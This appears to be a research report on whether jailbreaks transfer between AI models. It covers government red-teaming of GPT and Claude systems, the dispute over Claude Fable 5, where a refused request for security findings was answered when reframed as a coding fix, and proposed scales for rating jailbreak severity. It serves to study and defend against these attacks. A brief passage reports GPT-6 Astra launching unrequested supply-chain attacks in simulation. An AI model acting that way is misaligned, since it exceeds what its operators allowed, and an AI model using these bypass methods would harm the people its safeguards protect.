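The researchers generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three large open-weight models and tried six small ones, with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. The design missed an average of 32.4% fewer jailbreaks than the same guard reading only the prompt, and 17.4% fewer than the guard reading the large model's answer. It handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly, as the other two arrangements did, and made responses to them only 0.59% slower.

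The results behind the averages vary widely. The second average has a standard deviation of 44.7%, more than twice the average, so the design probably did worse than the ordinary guard in some combinations of model and attack.

A detector can work with much weaker transfer than an attacker needs. Suppose a jailbreak gets a harmful draft from the small model only 5% of the time. In 35 independent drafts, the largest number the researchers collected per prompt, the chance of at least one harmful draft is

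1 − 0.95³⁵ ≈ 0.83.

Small models sometimes produce unsafe text in response to harmless prompts too, so one unsafe draft is weak evidence of a jailbreak. The share of unsafe drafts differed enough between harmless prompts and jailbreaks to help tell them apart, even though transfer rates varied.

The defense is weaker evidence about why jailbreaks transfer. One of the small models, Meta's OPT-125M from 2022, never had refusal training, so it may produce a harmful draft simply because it answers any request. This matters little for detection. A jailbreak that works only on the large model is a bigger problem, because the small models' drafts would look harmless and the guard would have little more than the prompt to judge by.

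## Government red-teaming of one model at a time

Most research on why jailbreaks transfer has used open-weight models with no outside classifiers. Britain's AISI attacks the complete systems that developers offer to the public, often before release, and its experts work on each system separately. By late 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, and in 2026 they found more for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Skilled attackers can evidently break each of these systems when they focus on it, but this doesn't mean that a single prompt would work on all of them.

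### How AISI tests safeguards

AISI's red-teamers pose as attackers and try to get answers that a company's policies forbid. Their leader, Xander Davies, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), "We try really hard to get the answers out." They look for a universal jailbreak, which AISI defines as one that works across a range of malicious requests to a given model. When AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares systems, the jailbreak must also produce answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The time an expert needs to find such a jailbreak is a rough measure of how strong the safeguards are.

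Anthropic and OpenAI take part in the red-teaming voluntarily, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. OpenAI says that in the 2025 tests of its biosecurity safeguards, AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The two met about once a week. A jailbreak from one round could therefore fail in the next, even on the same model.

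OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than about ones that work for a single task, because a serious cyberattack takes a model dozens or hundreds of steps. Suppose an attacker needs a new jailbreak at every step, and each has a 90% chance of working. The chance of completing 50 steps without a block is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005.

An attacker can retry a blocked step, so their real odds are better than this, but every retry takes time and gives the developer another chance to notice the account. A universal jailbreak avoids most of that delay and risk of detection.

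### The 2025 baseline

AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025 and compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and over 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily in other areas, so the 7-hour figure does not show how long a cyber jailbreak would take.

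Each time comes from a single search, and some searches succeed early by luck. Suppose an expert is as likely to succeed in one minute of a search as in any other. If the two systems were equally hard to break, one search would still take at least 42 times as long as the other (7 hours against 10 minutes) with probability

2 / (1 + 42) ≈ 0.047.

Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests because AISI presumably chose the pair to illustrate progress.

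The experts' methods are more relevant to transfer than the time they took. On the first system, they found and applied a weakness that was already public, while on the second they had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. An attacker might reuse these on several poorly defended systems, much as many of FAR.AI's prepared attacks worked on both Grok and Gemini. But a public jailbreak may have been written for the system it broke, so AISI's findings are only weak evidence of transfer.

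More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of capability, with how often attacks from a public competition on AI agent security succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, so a linear relationship with GPQA score explains only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The comparison did not use results from the expert searches.

AISI attributes the strength of a model's safeguards mostly to how much effort its developer puts into them. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret messages that a weaker monitoring model cannot. If AISI is right, a jailbreak should transfer most easily among models whose developers have put little effort into safeguards, however capable those models are.

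### Six hours on GPT-5.5

AISI found a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The jailbreak elicited prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks. GPT-5.5's safeguards included trained refusals and a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picks out cyber content and a reasoning model then decides whether to block the answer.

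The jailbreak worked on every query, so the result can't be due to a few easy requests. But OpenAI chose the queries to match its own policies, so the result is not directly comparable with FAR.AI's.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks found in separate outside red-teaming campaigns, but this doesn't establish whether it would have blocked AISI's.

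One search in each area, taking six hours on cyber in 2026 and seven on biology in 2025, is too little evidence to conclude that cyber safeguards have caught up. If success is equally likely at any moment, a search that succeeds after six hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average search time of anywhere from 1.6 to 237 hours.

### New jailbreaks in every round on GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 followed in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of three models, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long agent tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making the model less skilled.

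By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

AISI's experts had information that real attackers lack. They knew the exact wording of the policies, could read the monitor's reasoning, and immediately saw how the classifiers labeled each attempt. An outsider would probably need longer. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave estimated that a determined expert would need weeks, and AISI's access may partly explain the difference. The GPT-5.6 times are also comparable with the six hours for GPT-5.5 only if the testers had the same access both times.

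New jailbreaks may keep appearing because monitoring misses some high-risk content. OpenAI reports that, on a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content but only 80.6% of high-risk cyber content. An attacker who can adapt has an incentive to look for what the monitor misses, though the model may still refuse the request.

OpenAI also used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The best one let an attacker complete 10.0% of a set of cyber tasks with the safeguards on. After further changes to the safeguards, that fell to 0%, but this result applies only to that jailbreak. AISI expected more, which suggests that blocking known attacks had not removed the underlying weakness.

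### Why a fixed test can miss what an adaptive one finds

FAR.AI sent 1,500 attacks to GPT-5.6 Sol, and none was universal in any domain, but AISI repeatedly found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. These results are compatible because FAR.AI chose its attacks in advance, while AISI's experts could change theirs after every refusal. FAR.AI's result is therefore poor evidence that Sol can withstand an expert who studies it.

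Adaptation may not explain the whole difference. FAR.AI tested Sol in the week after its launch, after OpenAI had worked to block AISI's jailbreaks. The two groups also used different requests and different standards for success, and AISI had inside access.

The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) allow a closer comparison because OpenAI ran known and new attacks on the same model with its safeguards on. Several used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws.

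| Cyber test of GPT-6 Astra | Result |
|---|---|
| Previously reported jailbreaks | No qualifying exploits on ExploitBench |
| Systematic variations on established attacks | No successful exploits on ExploitBench |
| OpenAI's search for new jailbreak techniques | Found jailbreaks that elicited help with exploit development |
| Four private red-teaming organizations | Found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

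The new search found jailbreaks that testers would have missed if they had only repeated and varied the known attacks. OpenAI has since added mitigations for them. The comparison isn't perfect, because a known jailbreak had to produce an exploit that qualified on the benchmark, while a new one apparently counted if it elicited help with developing an exploit.

The private teams' result shows how much the outcome of an adaptive test depends on who runs it. In much of OpenAI's internal red-teaming, testers had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, whereas the private teams received feedback on which safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI's criteria also considered whether a jailbreak made the model less skilled, so the teams may have found weaker jailbreaks that didn't count.

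#### Old prompts on new OpenAI models

OpenAI also ran a fixed test on its models without the production safeguards. Attacker models had written the prompts to jailbreak past GPT models. The table gives the share of cyber prompts on which each model refused unsafe help:

| Model | Refused |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% |

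Prompts aimed at older models still worked on Astra 8.5% of the time and on the cheaper GPT-6 Sol about 20% of the time. This is direct evidence of transfer, but only between models from one developer.

OpenAI had trained Astra on attacks of this kind, so the model's improvement might not extend to unfamiliar ones. To check, OpenAI took half the test prompts from an attacker model whose prompts it had kept out of training. The 91.5% figure combines both halves, so it can't show whether Astra resisted the unfamiliar attacker as well as the familiar one.

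Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe help on 41% of OpenAI's prompts. This makes it more likely that classifiers outside the model contributed a good deal to its perfect record in FAR.AI's test. However, the two tests used different prompts, and OpenAI's were written specifically to beat GPT models.

OpenAI's adaptive test is stricter. The attacker can respond to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attack in a given budget. If a model had an independent 99% chance of resisting each attack, the chance of resisting 100 in a row would be

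0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A model that does very well in a test with one attempt per prompt can therefore still be likely to fail against someone who keeps trying. Astra also did better than earlier models in this test, where the attackers were quite different from those used in its training.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured what the models could do with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) examined whether Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, would launch attacks that nobody had asked for. Because these safeguards were off, the attacks in the two reports are not evidence of a jailbreak.

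### A thousand hours on Claude Fable 5

Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours. This doesn't show that the model is an exception to AISI's record, because it covers only what these participants found in the time they had. AISI or anyone else could still find a universal jailbreak.

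The 1,000 hours are also hard to compare with AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5. 250 people spending four hours each would reach 1,000 hours without any of them working as long as AISI did. Much of an adaptive search is learning how one system responds, and participants who don't share what they learn must each start from the beginning. AISI's experts may also have more experience, and on GPT-5.6 they had inside access.

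The definition of "universal" could also be disputed. Anthropic uses the term for a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviors, which may be stricter than AISI's definition. A jailbreak that worked on many cyber requests but failed on the most dangerous ones could count as universal for AISI but not for Anthropic.

The bounty is still evidence that Fable 5 is hard to break. Its result is consistent with FAR.AI's fixed test, in which no attack was universal on Fable 5, and with Franco's low cyber success rates. AISI's statement that it had broken every system it tested predates Fable 5 by about half a year.

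### Separate jailbreaks for separate systems

Ten systems could each have a universal jailbreak that fails on the other nine, and AISI's success rate would still be 100%.

Some of AISI's jailbreaks may well be specific to one system. GPT-5.6 Sol has classifiers that detect patterns inside the model that may precede harmful content. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains the classifiers separately for each one. An attack that experts adjusted until it got past Sol's classifiers may have no advantage against another model's classifiers.

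Jailbreaks seem more likely to transfer between models from the same company. Sol and its two smaller siblings, Terra and Luna, share a monitor design, so an attack that gets past the monitor on Sol may also get past it on the others, though it would still have to overcome each model's refusals. Monitors presumably differ more between companies, but the underlying models may still share weaknesses in their refusal training.

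Outsiders cannot repeat the GPT-5.5 result or try the same jailbreak on Claude, because AISI and OpenAI have not published the jailbreaks. The accounts of AISI's findings on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 come from OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI had little incentive to exaggerate these failures, which makes the reports more credible, but it decided how much detail to include.

AISI could try each of its jailbreaks on the other systems and publish only the success rates. It would need to run these tests before reporting the jailbreaks to the other developers. Otherwise, a failure might only mean that a developer had already blocked the attack.

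## The 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, one reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic responded that weaker models could produce the same output. Its evidence suggests that the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. But the evidence is almost no help in judging whether jailbreaks transfer between models, because Anthropic reports that the other models found the same flaws without a jailbreak.

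### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive security program, received access.

Within days, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy then met White House officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. The officials decided to cut off access, and President Trump approved.

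Anthropic received the export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS calls the directive the first use of such authorities to restrict an AI model.

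CNAS and Anthropic give different accounts of the days before the order. CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. CNAS also mentions jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received only one jailbreak. If there were others, Anthropic's later tests may not have covered them.

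On June 26, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### What the Amazon researchers did

The fullest outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a company that helps organizations handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic privately sent her the Amazon report and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report.

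By her account, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new programs with flaws the researchers had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for security findings but then provided them in response to an ordinary coding request. The researchers used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

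Because the flaws were already known, it was easy to check what the model found, but the report could not show whether the technique would uncover unknown flaws. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the report discussed no new flaws in real code.

She does not consider the technique a bypass. Defenders need a model that can repair code, explain why the repair matters and test it, and she argues that Anthropic could not block this without making the model worse at defense. Kahn (2026), reporting for Fortune, points out, however, that the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws.

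The technique fits the usual definition of a jailbreak, since it obtained help that Fable 5 had refused to give. But it is a marginal example, because Anthropic places the behavior in its safety margin, which covers requests that are probably harmless.

Moussouris's argument also suggests that models could share a weakness because their developers set similar policies, even if their training has no flaw in common. If a developer blocks requests to find software vulnerabilities but allows requests to fix them, users can get around the block by asking for fixes. She says every capable model has this problem. If so, the technique should transfer to any model with a similar policy, though a model that allows both kinds of request would have no block to get around. Her account of the report does not include a test of this on other companies' models.

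Moussouris writes, though, that the researchers made the direct request to three Claude models, Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, and she mentions a refusal only from Fable 5. If Mythos answered the request, the refusal probably came from Fable 5's additional safeguards rather than the underlying model. The technique would then have exposed a gap in those safeguards, and there would be little reason to expect the same gap in a competitor's product unless its safeguards separated allowed from refused requests in a similar way.

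A separate public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 that week shows how easily testers can mistake one model's output for another's. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

### Anthropic's replication on other models

Anthropic checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Many less capable models identified the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Every model that Anthropic tested could also produce the single exploit demonstration. It names eight:

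- Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7

This is good evidence that the output was not unique to Fable 5. If even one widely available model can produce the demonstration, an attacker doesn't need Fable 5 to get it. It therefore matters little that the eight models are not eight independent confirmations, since five are Anthropic's own.

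The main weakness of the comparison is that Anthropic ran it itself and published few details. Anthropic does not say how many attempts each model needed or how much a person helped, which could matter because the original process involved several manual steps. If Fable 5 succeeded on the first try and Haiku 4.5 needed an expert to correct it repeatedly, the two models would be less alike than Anthropic's summary suggests.

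An open letter calling for an end to the controls gives Anthropic some support. About 100 security professionals had signed it by June 15, according to Kahn. The letter says that GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and a Kimi model can review code for flaws in a similar way. But Moussouris, who signed it, writes that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report, so the letter is better evidence of what security tools can generally do than of this particular result.

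None of this shows that the jailbreak transferred. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that other public models could find the flaws "without requiring a bypass". If GPT-5.5 finds every flaw when asked directly, its baseline compliance on these requests is 100%, and no jailbreak can raise it. The comparison doesn't show how vulnerable GPT-5.5 is to the technique on requests that it normally refuses.

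The evidence is less clear for the exploit demonstration. Anthropic's remark that no bypass was needed was about finding the flaws, and it did not explain in its later post how it prompted the eight models to produce the exploit code. Some of them may have needed a workaround, but that would be transfer only if the same technique had worked.

### Why officials might still have worried

The government was reportedly concerned about what else the technique could unlock. AInauten's *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* describes the concern as a possible jailbreak that could draw Mythos-level capabilities out of Fable 5. This fits Moussouris's account that the researchers were trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards so that the underlying Mythos model would look for flaws.

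Anthropic's own claims make the concern reasonable. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The later Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, built working exploits for known Firefox flaws in nearly every trial. If a simple technique gave the public access to that level of skill, GPT-5.5's ability to find a few minor flaws would hardly matter.

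Anthropic argued that its model is exceptionally capable but that the safeguards held. An official could believe Anthropic about the model's abilities and still doubt that the safeguards worked. Many of Anthropic's supporters argued instead that there was less to guard against, and the open letter describes Mythos-class models as good at these tasks but "not uniquely good".

Anthropic says the technique did not expose any unique Mythos-level abilities, but its replication doesn't settle this, because the tasks were too easy to separate strong models from weak ones. A better test would try the technique on Fable 5, with its original safeguards in place, using flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If the technique found none of 60 such flaws, the rule of three would put its true success rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence. Anthropic describes no test of this kind.

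There is reason to think the technique would not have unlocked much more. Many jailbreaks unlock only one behavior, and a request to chain several exploits looks much less like routine coding than a request for a repair does. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks that get through.

But experts had already made more progress against Fable 5 by other means. CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider even limited jailbreaks dangerous in high-risk fields.

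Researchers at CAISI, the government's testing center, later examined both the original and the updated safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that these were "extraordinarily strong". The judgment carries some weight because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. But the report of it comes from Anthropic, which gave no figures, and strong safeguards can still have a gap that one technique exploits.

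### Interests on each side

Anthropic had a reason to call the jailbreak minor. It had just lost its two newest models, and it warned that applying the same standard to other companies would essentially halt new releases. It also chose the outside expert who reviewed the report.

Moussouris had opposed broad export controls on security work for years. She served on the US expert group that won exemptions for defensive activity in an international arms-control agreement, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Her company also works in the field she says the order harmed. Her opposition to the order is therefore unsurprising. Her account of the test material is more useful as evidence, because Amazon or the government could contradict it if it were wrong.

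Amazon's motives are harder to judge. It sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud service, so the suspension affected its own customers. Kahn writes that it was unclear why Amazon tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic. Amazon did not confirm that it had run the tests, and said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". In comments carried by CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner questioned the administration's motives, pointing to its hostility toward Anthropic and its record of weakening other export controls. Kahn also relays an Axios report that the choice of Moussouris may have inflamed the dispute because the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat". That claim came from one unnamed source. Political hostility might help explain why officials acted so quickly,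 but it does not affect whether the technique could reach Mythos-level skill.

### The new classifier and its cost

To resolve the dispute, Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says can find the same flaws, so the 99% figure doesn't mean that 99% of attackers get no answer. The block may only change which model finds the flaws. It could still be worthwhile if the technique might otherwise have gotten a better answer from Fable 5, which is reportedly what worried officials.

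Anthropic says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. Even a small increase could affect many ordinary users, because attacks are rare compared with normal use. Suppose 100 of every million coding requests use the technique to do harm, and the classifier stops 99 of them. If it also flags an extra 0.5% of the other 999,900 requests, it interrupts about 5,000 harmless ones, or roughly 50 for each attack it stops.

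According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 before this change because its safeguards made it refuse some test prompts or pass them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defense. She was at least partly right about the second point. Whether the fix was meaningful depends on how well the classifier handles variations on the technique, which the 99% figure does not measure.

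In September, Anthropic relaxed its rules on finding software flaws with Fable 5.1, so some help that had required a workaround in June became available on request.

### A scale for jailbreak severity

The dispute had dragged on partly because the two sides had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic began drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

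An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or other available tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many different tasks |
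| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. The assessor may not lower that level but may raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick fix or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one.

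The quality of the output counts toward capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws and only three are real, an attacker still needs the expertise to recognize those three, so the jailbreak should score lower. The prompting skill required is scored on a separate axis, ease of weaponization. A jailbreak that only a highly experienced prompter can use may still provide help that would impress a professional hacker, in which case it would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

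If Anthropic's replication is right, the Amazon technique provides no capability gain and rates CJS-0, even though it was simple and the press had described it. But an assessor who shared the officials' concern would want to test it on harder tasks before giving it that rating, and the rating could depend on which tasks they chose.

Anthropic helped write a scale that would probably have settled the June dispute in its favor, so others have reason to check the scoring. But Anthropic is not alone in emphasizing capability gain. CNAS had independently proposed judging jailbreaks partly by whether they unlock abilities already available elsewhere.

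#### The same output at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scoring with three hypothetical jailbreaks that get a model to find the Log4Shell flaw, two set in December 2021 and one set today.

In 2021, the capability gain would have been large, but a technique that finds only this one flaw would have scored zero for breadth, lowering the total. The assessor could have raised the rating, because Anthropic allows this when a jailbreak reveals a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. Today the capability gain is zero, so the scoring ends at CJS-0 even if the technique is public and works on the first try.

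A severity rating can therefore become outdated without anyone fixing the jailbreak. This could happen quickly, since leading open-weight models were only months behind closed ones on AISI's cyber tests. A jailbreak that provided a large gain in June might provide none by the end of the year. Anthropic's comparison with other models likewise applies to June 2026, so later improvements in those models don't affect it.

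#### No score for transfer

None of the four axes measures how many models a jailbreak works on. The bounty company 0DIN's own framework, *Jailbreak Evaluation*, rates a jailbreak as more severe the more models and vendors it affects.

Ignoring transfer could lead developers to underrate a jailbreak on Anthropic's scale. Suppose three equally capable models all refuse one kind of exploit request, and a single prompt unlocks all three. Each developer could point out that the other two models, once jailbroken, provide the same help. If those jailbroken models counted as existing tools, all three developers could report zero capability gain, even though attackers had gained an ability that nobody had offered before.

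The sensible baseline is what other models will do without a jailbreak. Anthropic used that baseline in June when it said other models needed no bypass, but its description of the capability-gain axis does not clearly exclude jailbroken models from the comparison. A final version should exclude them, because otherwise a jailbreak that transfers widely could score lower than one that works on a single model.

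### Testing each reported jailbreak across models

CNAS published its proposal on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Under the proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would run a standing process for jailbreak reports. Officials would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test them on models across the industry, assess the severity, and decide what to share and publish.

CNAS also suggests four axes. Three roughly match Anthropic's: universality corresponds to breadth, unlocks to capability gain, and diffusion to discoverability. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended agent task. Anthropic has no separate axis for this, though it matters a lot for cyberattacks that take many steps. CNAS has no direct equivalent of Anthropic's axis for ease of weaponization.

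Neither set of axes includes the number of vulnerable models, but the testing that CNAS proposes would produce that number anyway. To interpret it, officials would need to send each model the direct request as well as the jailbreak:

| Direct request | Request with the jailbreak | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Answered | Evidence that the jailbreak transferred |
| Refused | Refused | No sign of transfer in this test |
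| Answered | Answered | Nothing about transfer, because the model did not need a jailbreak |

If the other models also answered the reworded request, Anthropic's June statement would put them in the last row for the flaws in the Amazon report. To learn anything about transfer, officials would therefore have needed additional requests that the other models refused. With eight models and two versions of each request, this would have taken 16 runs per request, plus any repeats to allow for chance, which is a small test compared with a decision that took a product away from all its users.

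Testing variants of the prompt would help show whether a patch blocks only one wording or makes the model more broadly resistant. The results would also give an assessor the baseline needed to score capability gain without relying on the company whose model is under investigation.

CNAS wants the government to match its response to the severity of the jailbreak. The options range from patching one jailbreak to checking users' identities to cutting off public access. In June, the government imposed controls that led to a complete shutdown while the severity was still in dispute.

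Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. These commitments would get information to officials sooner, but they do not include routine testing of whether jailbreaks found on one company's models work on another's.

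On November 10, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. It was the industry's second such proposal, and five months after the order it had not been adopted as a standard.

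## Whether a jailbroken model keeps its cyber skill

A model can comply with a request and still get it wrong. FAR.AI's evaluators could have passed an exploit that would never run. A jailbreak that transfers to a second model is little use to an attacker if that model writes broken code.

Suppose one jailbreak gets each of two models to attempt 80% of a set of hacking tasks. The weaker model solves 20% of the tasks it attempts, and the stronger one solves 70%. The share of all tasks that yields a useful result is then

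- 0.80 × 0.20 = 16% for the weaker model
- 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% for the stronger model

A test that counted only compliance would give both models the same score, even though the jailbreak is three and a half times as useful on the stronger one. The example assumes no jailbreak tax, meaning that each model works as well under the jailbreak as without it, and that the models are as willing to attempt hard tasks as easy ones.

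### Early measurements of the jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and defined the loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Jailbroken answers about weapons are hard to grade because the judge needs expertise and must know how well the model would have done without safeguards. The researchers avoided both problems by making models refuse mathematics and biology questions with known answers. They instructed some models to refuse and trained others to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded math problems to mention subjects such as bombs, which triggered the model's existing refusals.

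They then calculated

tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy,

where jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered. A model that normally gets 90% right and gets 45% right when jailbroken pays a tax of 50%.

The loss of accuracy varied widely among the eight attacks. One that used another AI model to keep rewriting the prompt cut math accuracy by up to 92%. A simple counter-instruction caused no loss, so teaching the models to refuse had not damaged their underlying ability. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy, so an attack's success rate can't be used to judge the quality of the answers.

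They also compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the larger ones did not pay a lower tax.

### Smaller losses on stronger Claude models

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that stronger models do lose less capability when jailbroken. The researchers, all at Anthropic, tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had been attacking deployed safeguards.

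Four of the five benchmarks test biology, and the fifth, GPQA Diamond, has graduate-level science questions, so none tests cyber skill. All the questions are harmless and serve as a proxy for dangerous biological work.

For every jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They did the same without a jailbreak, then calculated the fraction of the original accuracy that each jailbreak removed. They report the average loss for the first and last rows below, and the other averages are calculated from their accuracy figures.

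| Model | Average loss, all five benchmarks | GPQA accuracy, no jailbreak | GPQA accuracy, average under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 64.6% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 70.2% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 74.2% | 56.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 83.3% | 68.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4% | 85.9% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 7.7% | 92.4% | 87.3% |

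With maximum reasoning, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker may therefore get more help from jailbreaking a strong model than from using a weaker one that answers freely.

This loss of skill also widens the gap between the two models in the opening example. If the weaker model lost 33.1% of its skill and the stronger one 7.7%, their useful results would fall to about 11% and 52%, making the jailbreak nearly five times as useful on the stronger model. The loss figures come from science questions, so they are only a rough guide to how much hacking skill a model would lose.

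Guessing makes the losses look smaller than they are, especially for weak models. GPQA offers four choices, so a model that has lost all its skill would still score about 25%. Haiku 4.5 lost 64% of its advantage over guessing (25.5 of 39.6 points), while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 8%. Writing a working exploit isn't multiple choice, so a weak model might lose more on cyber tasks than the table suggests.

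There may also be an error in the other direction. Zhu and colleagues calculate accuracy over all questions, whereas the 2025 study left out those a model didn't answer. If a jailbreak made a harmless question look suspicious and the model refused to answer, Zhu and colleagues would count the refusal as lost skill.

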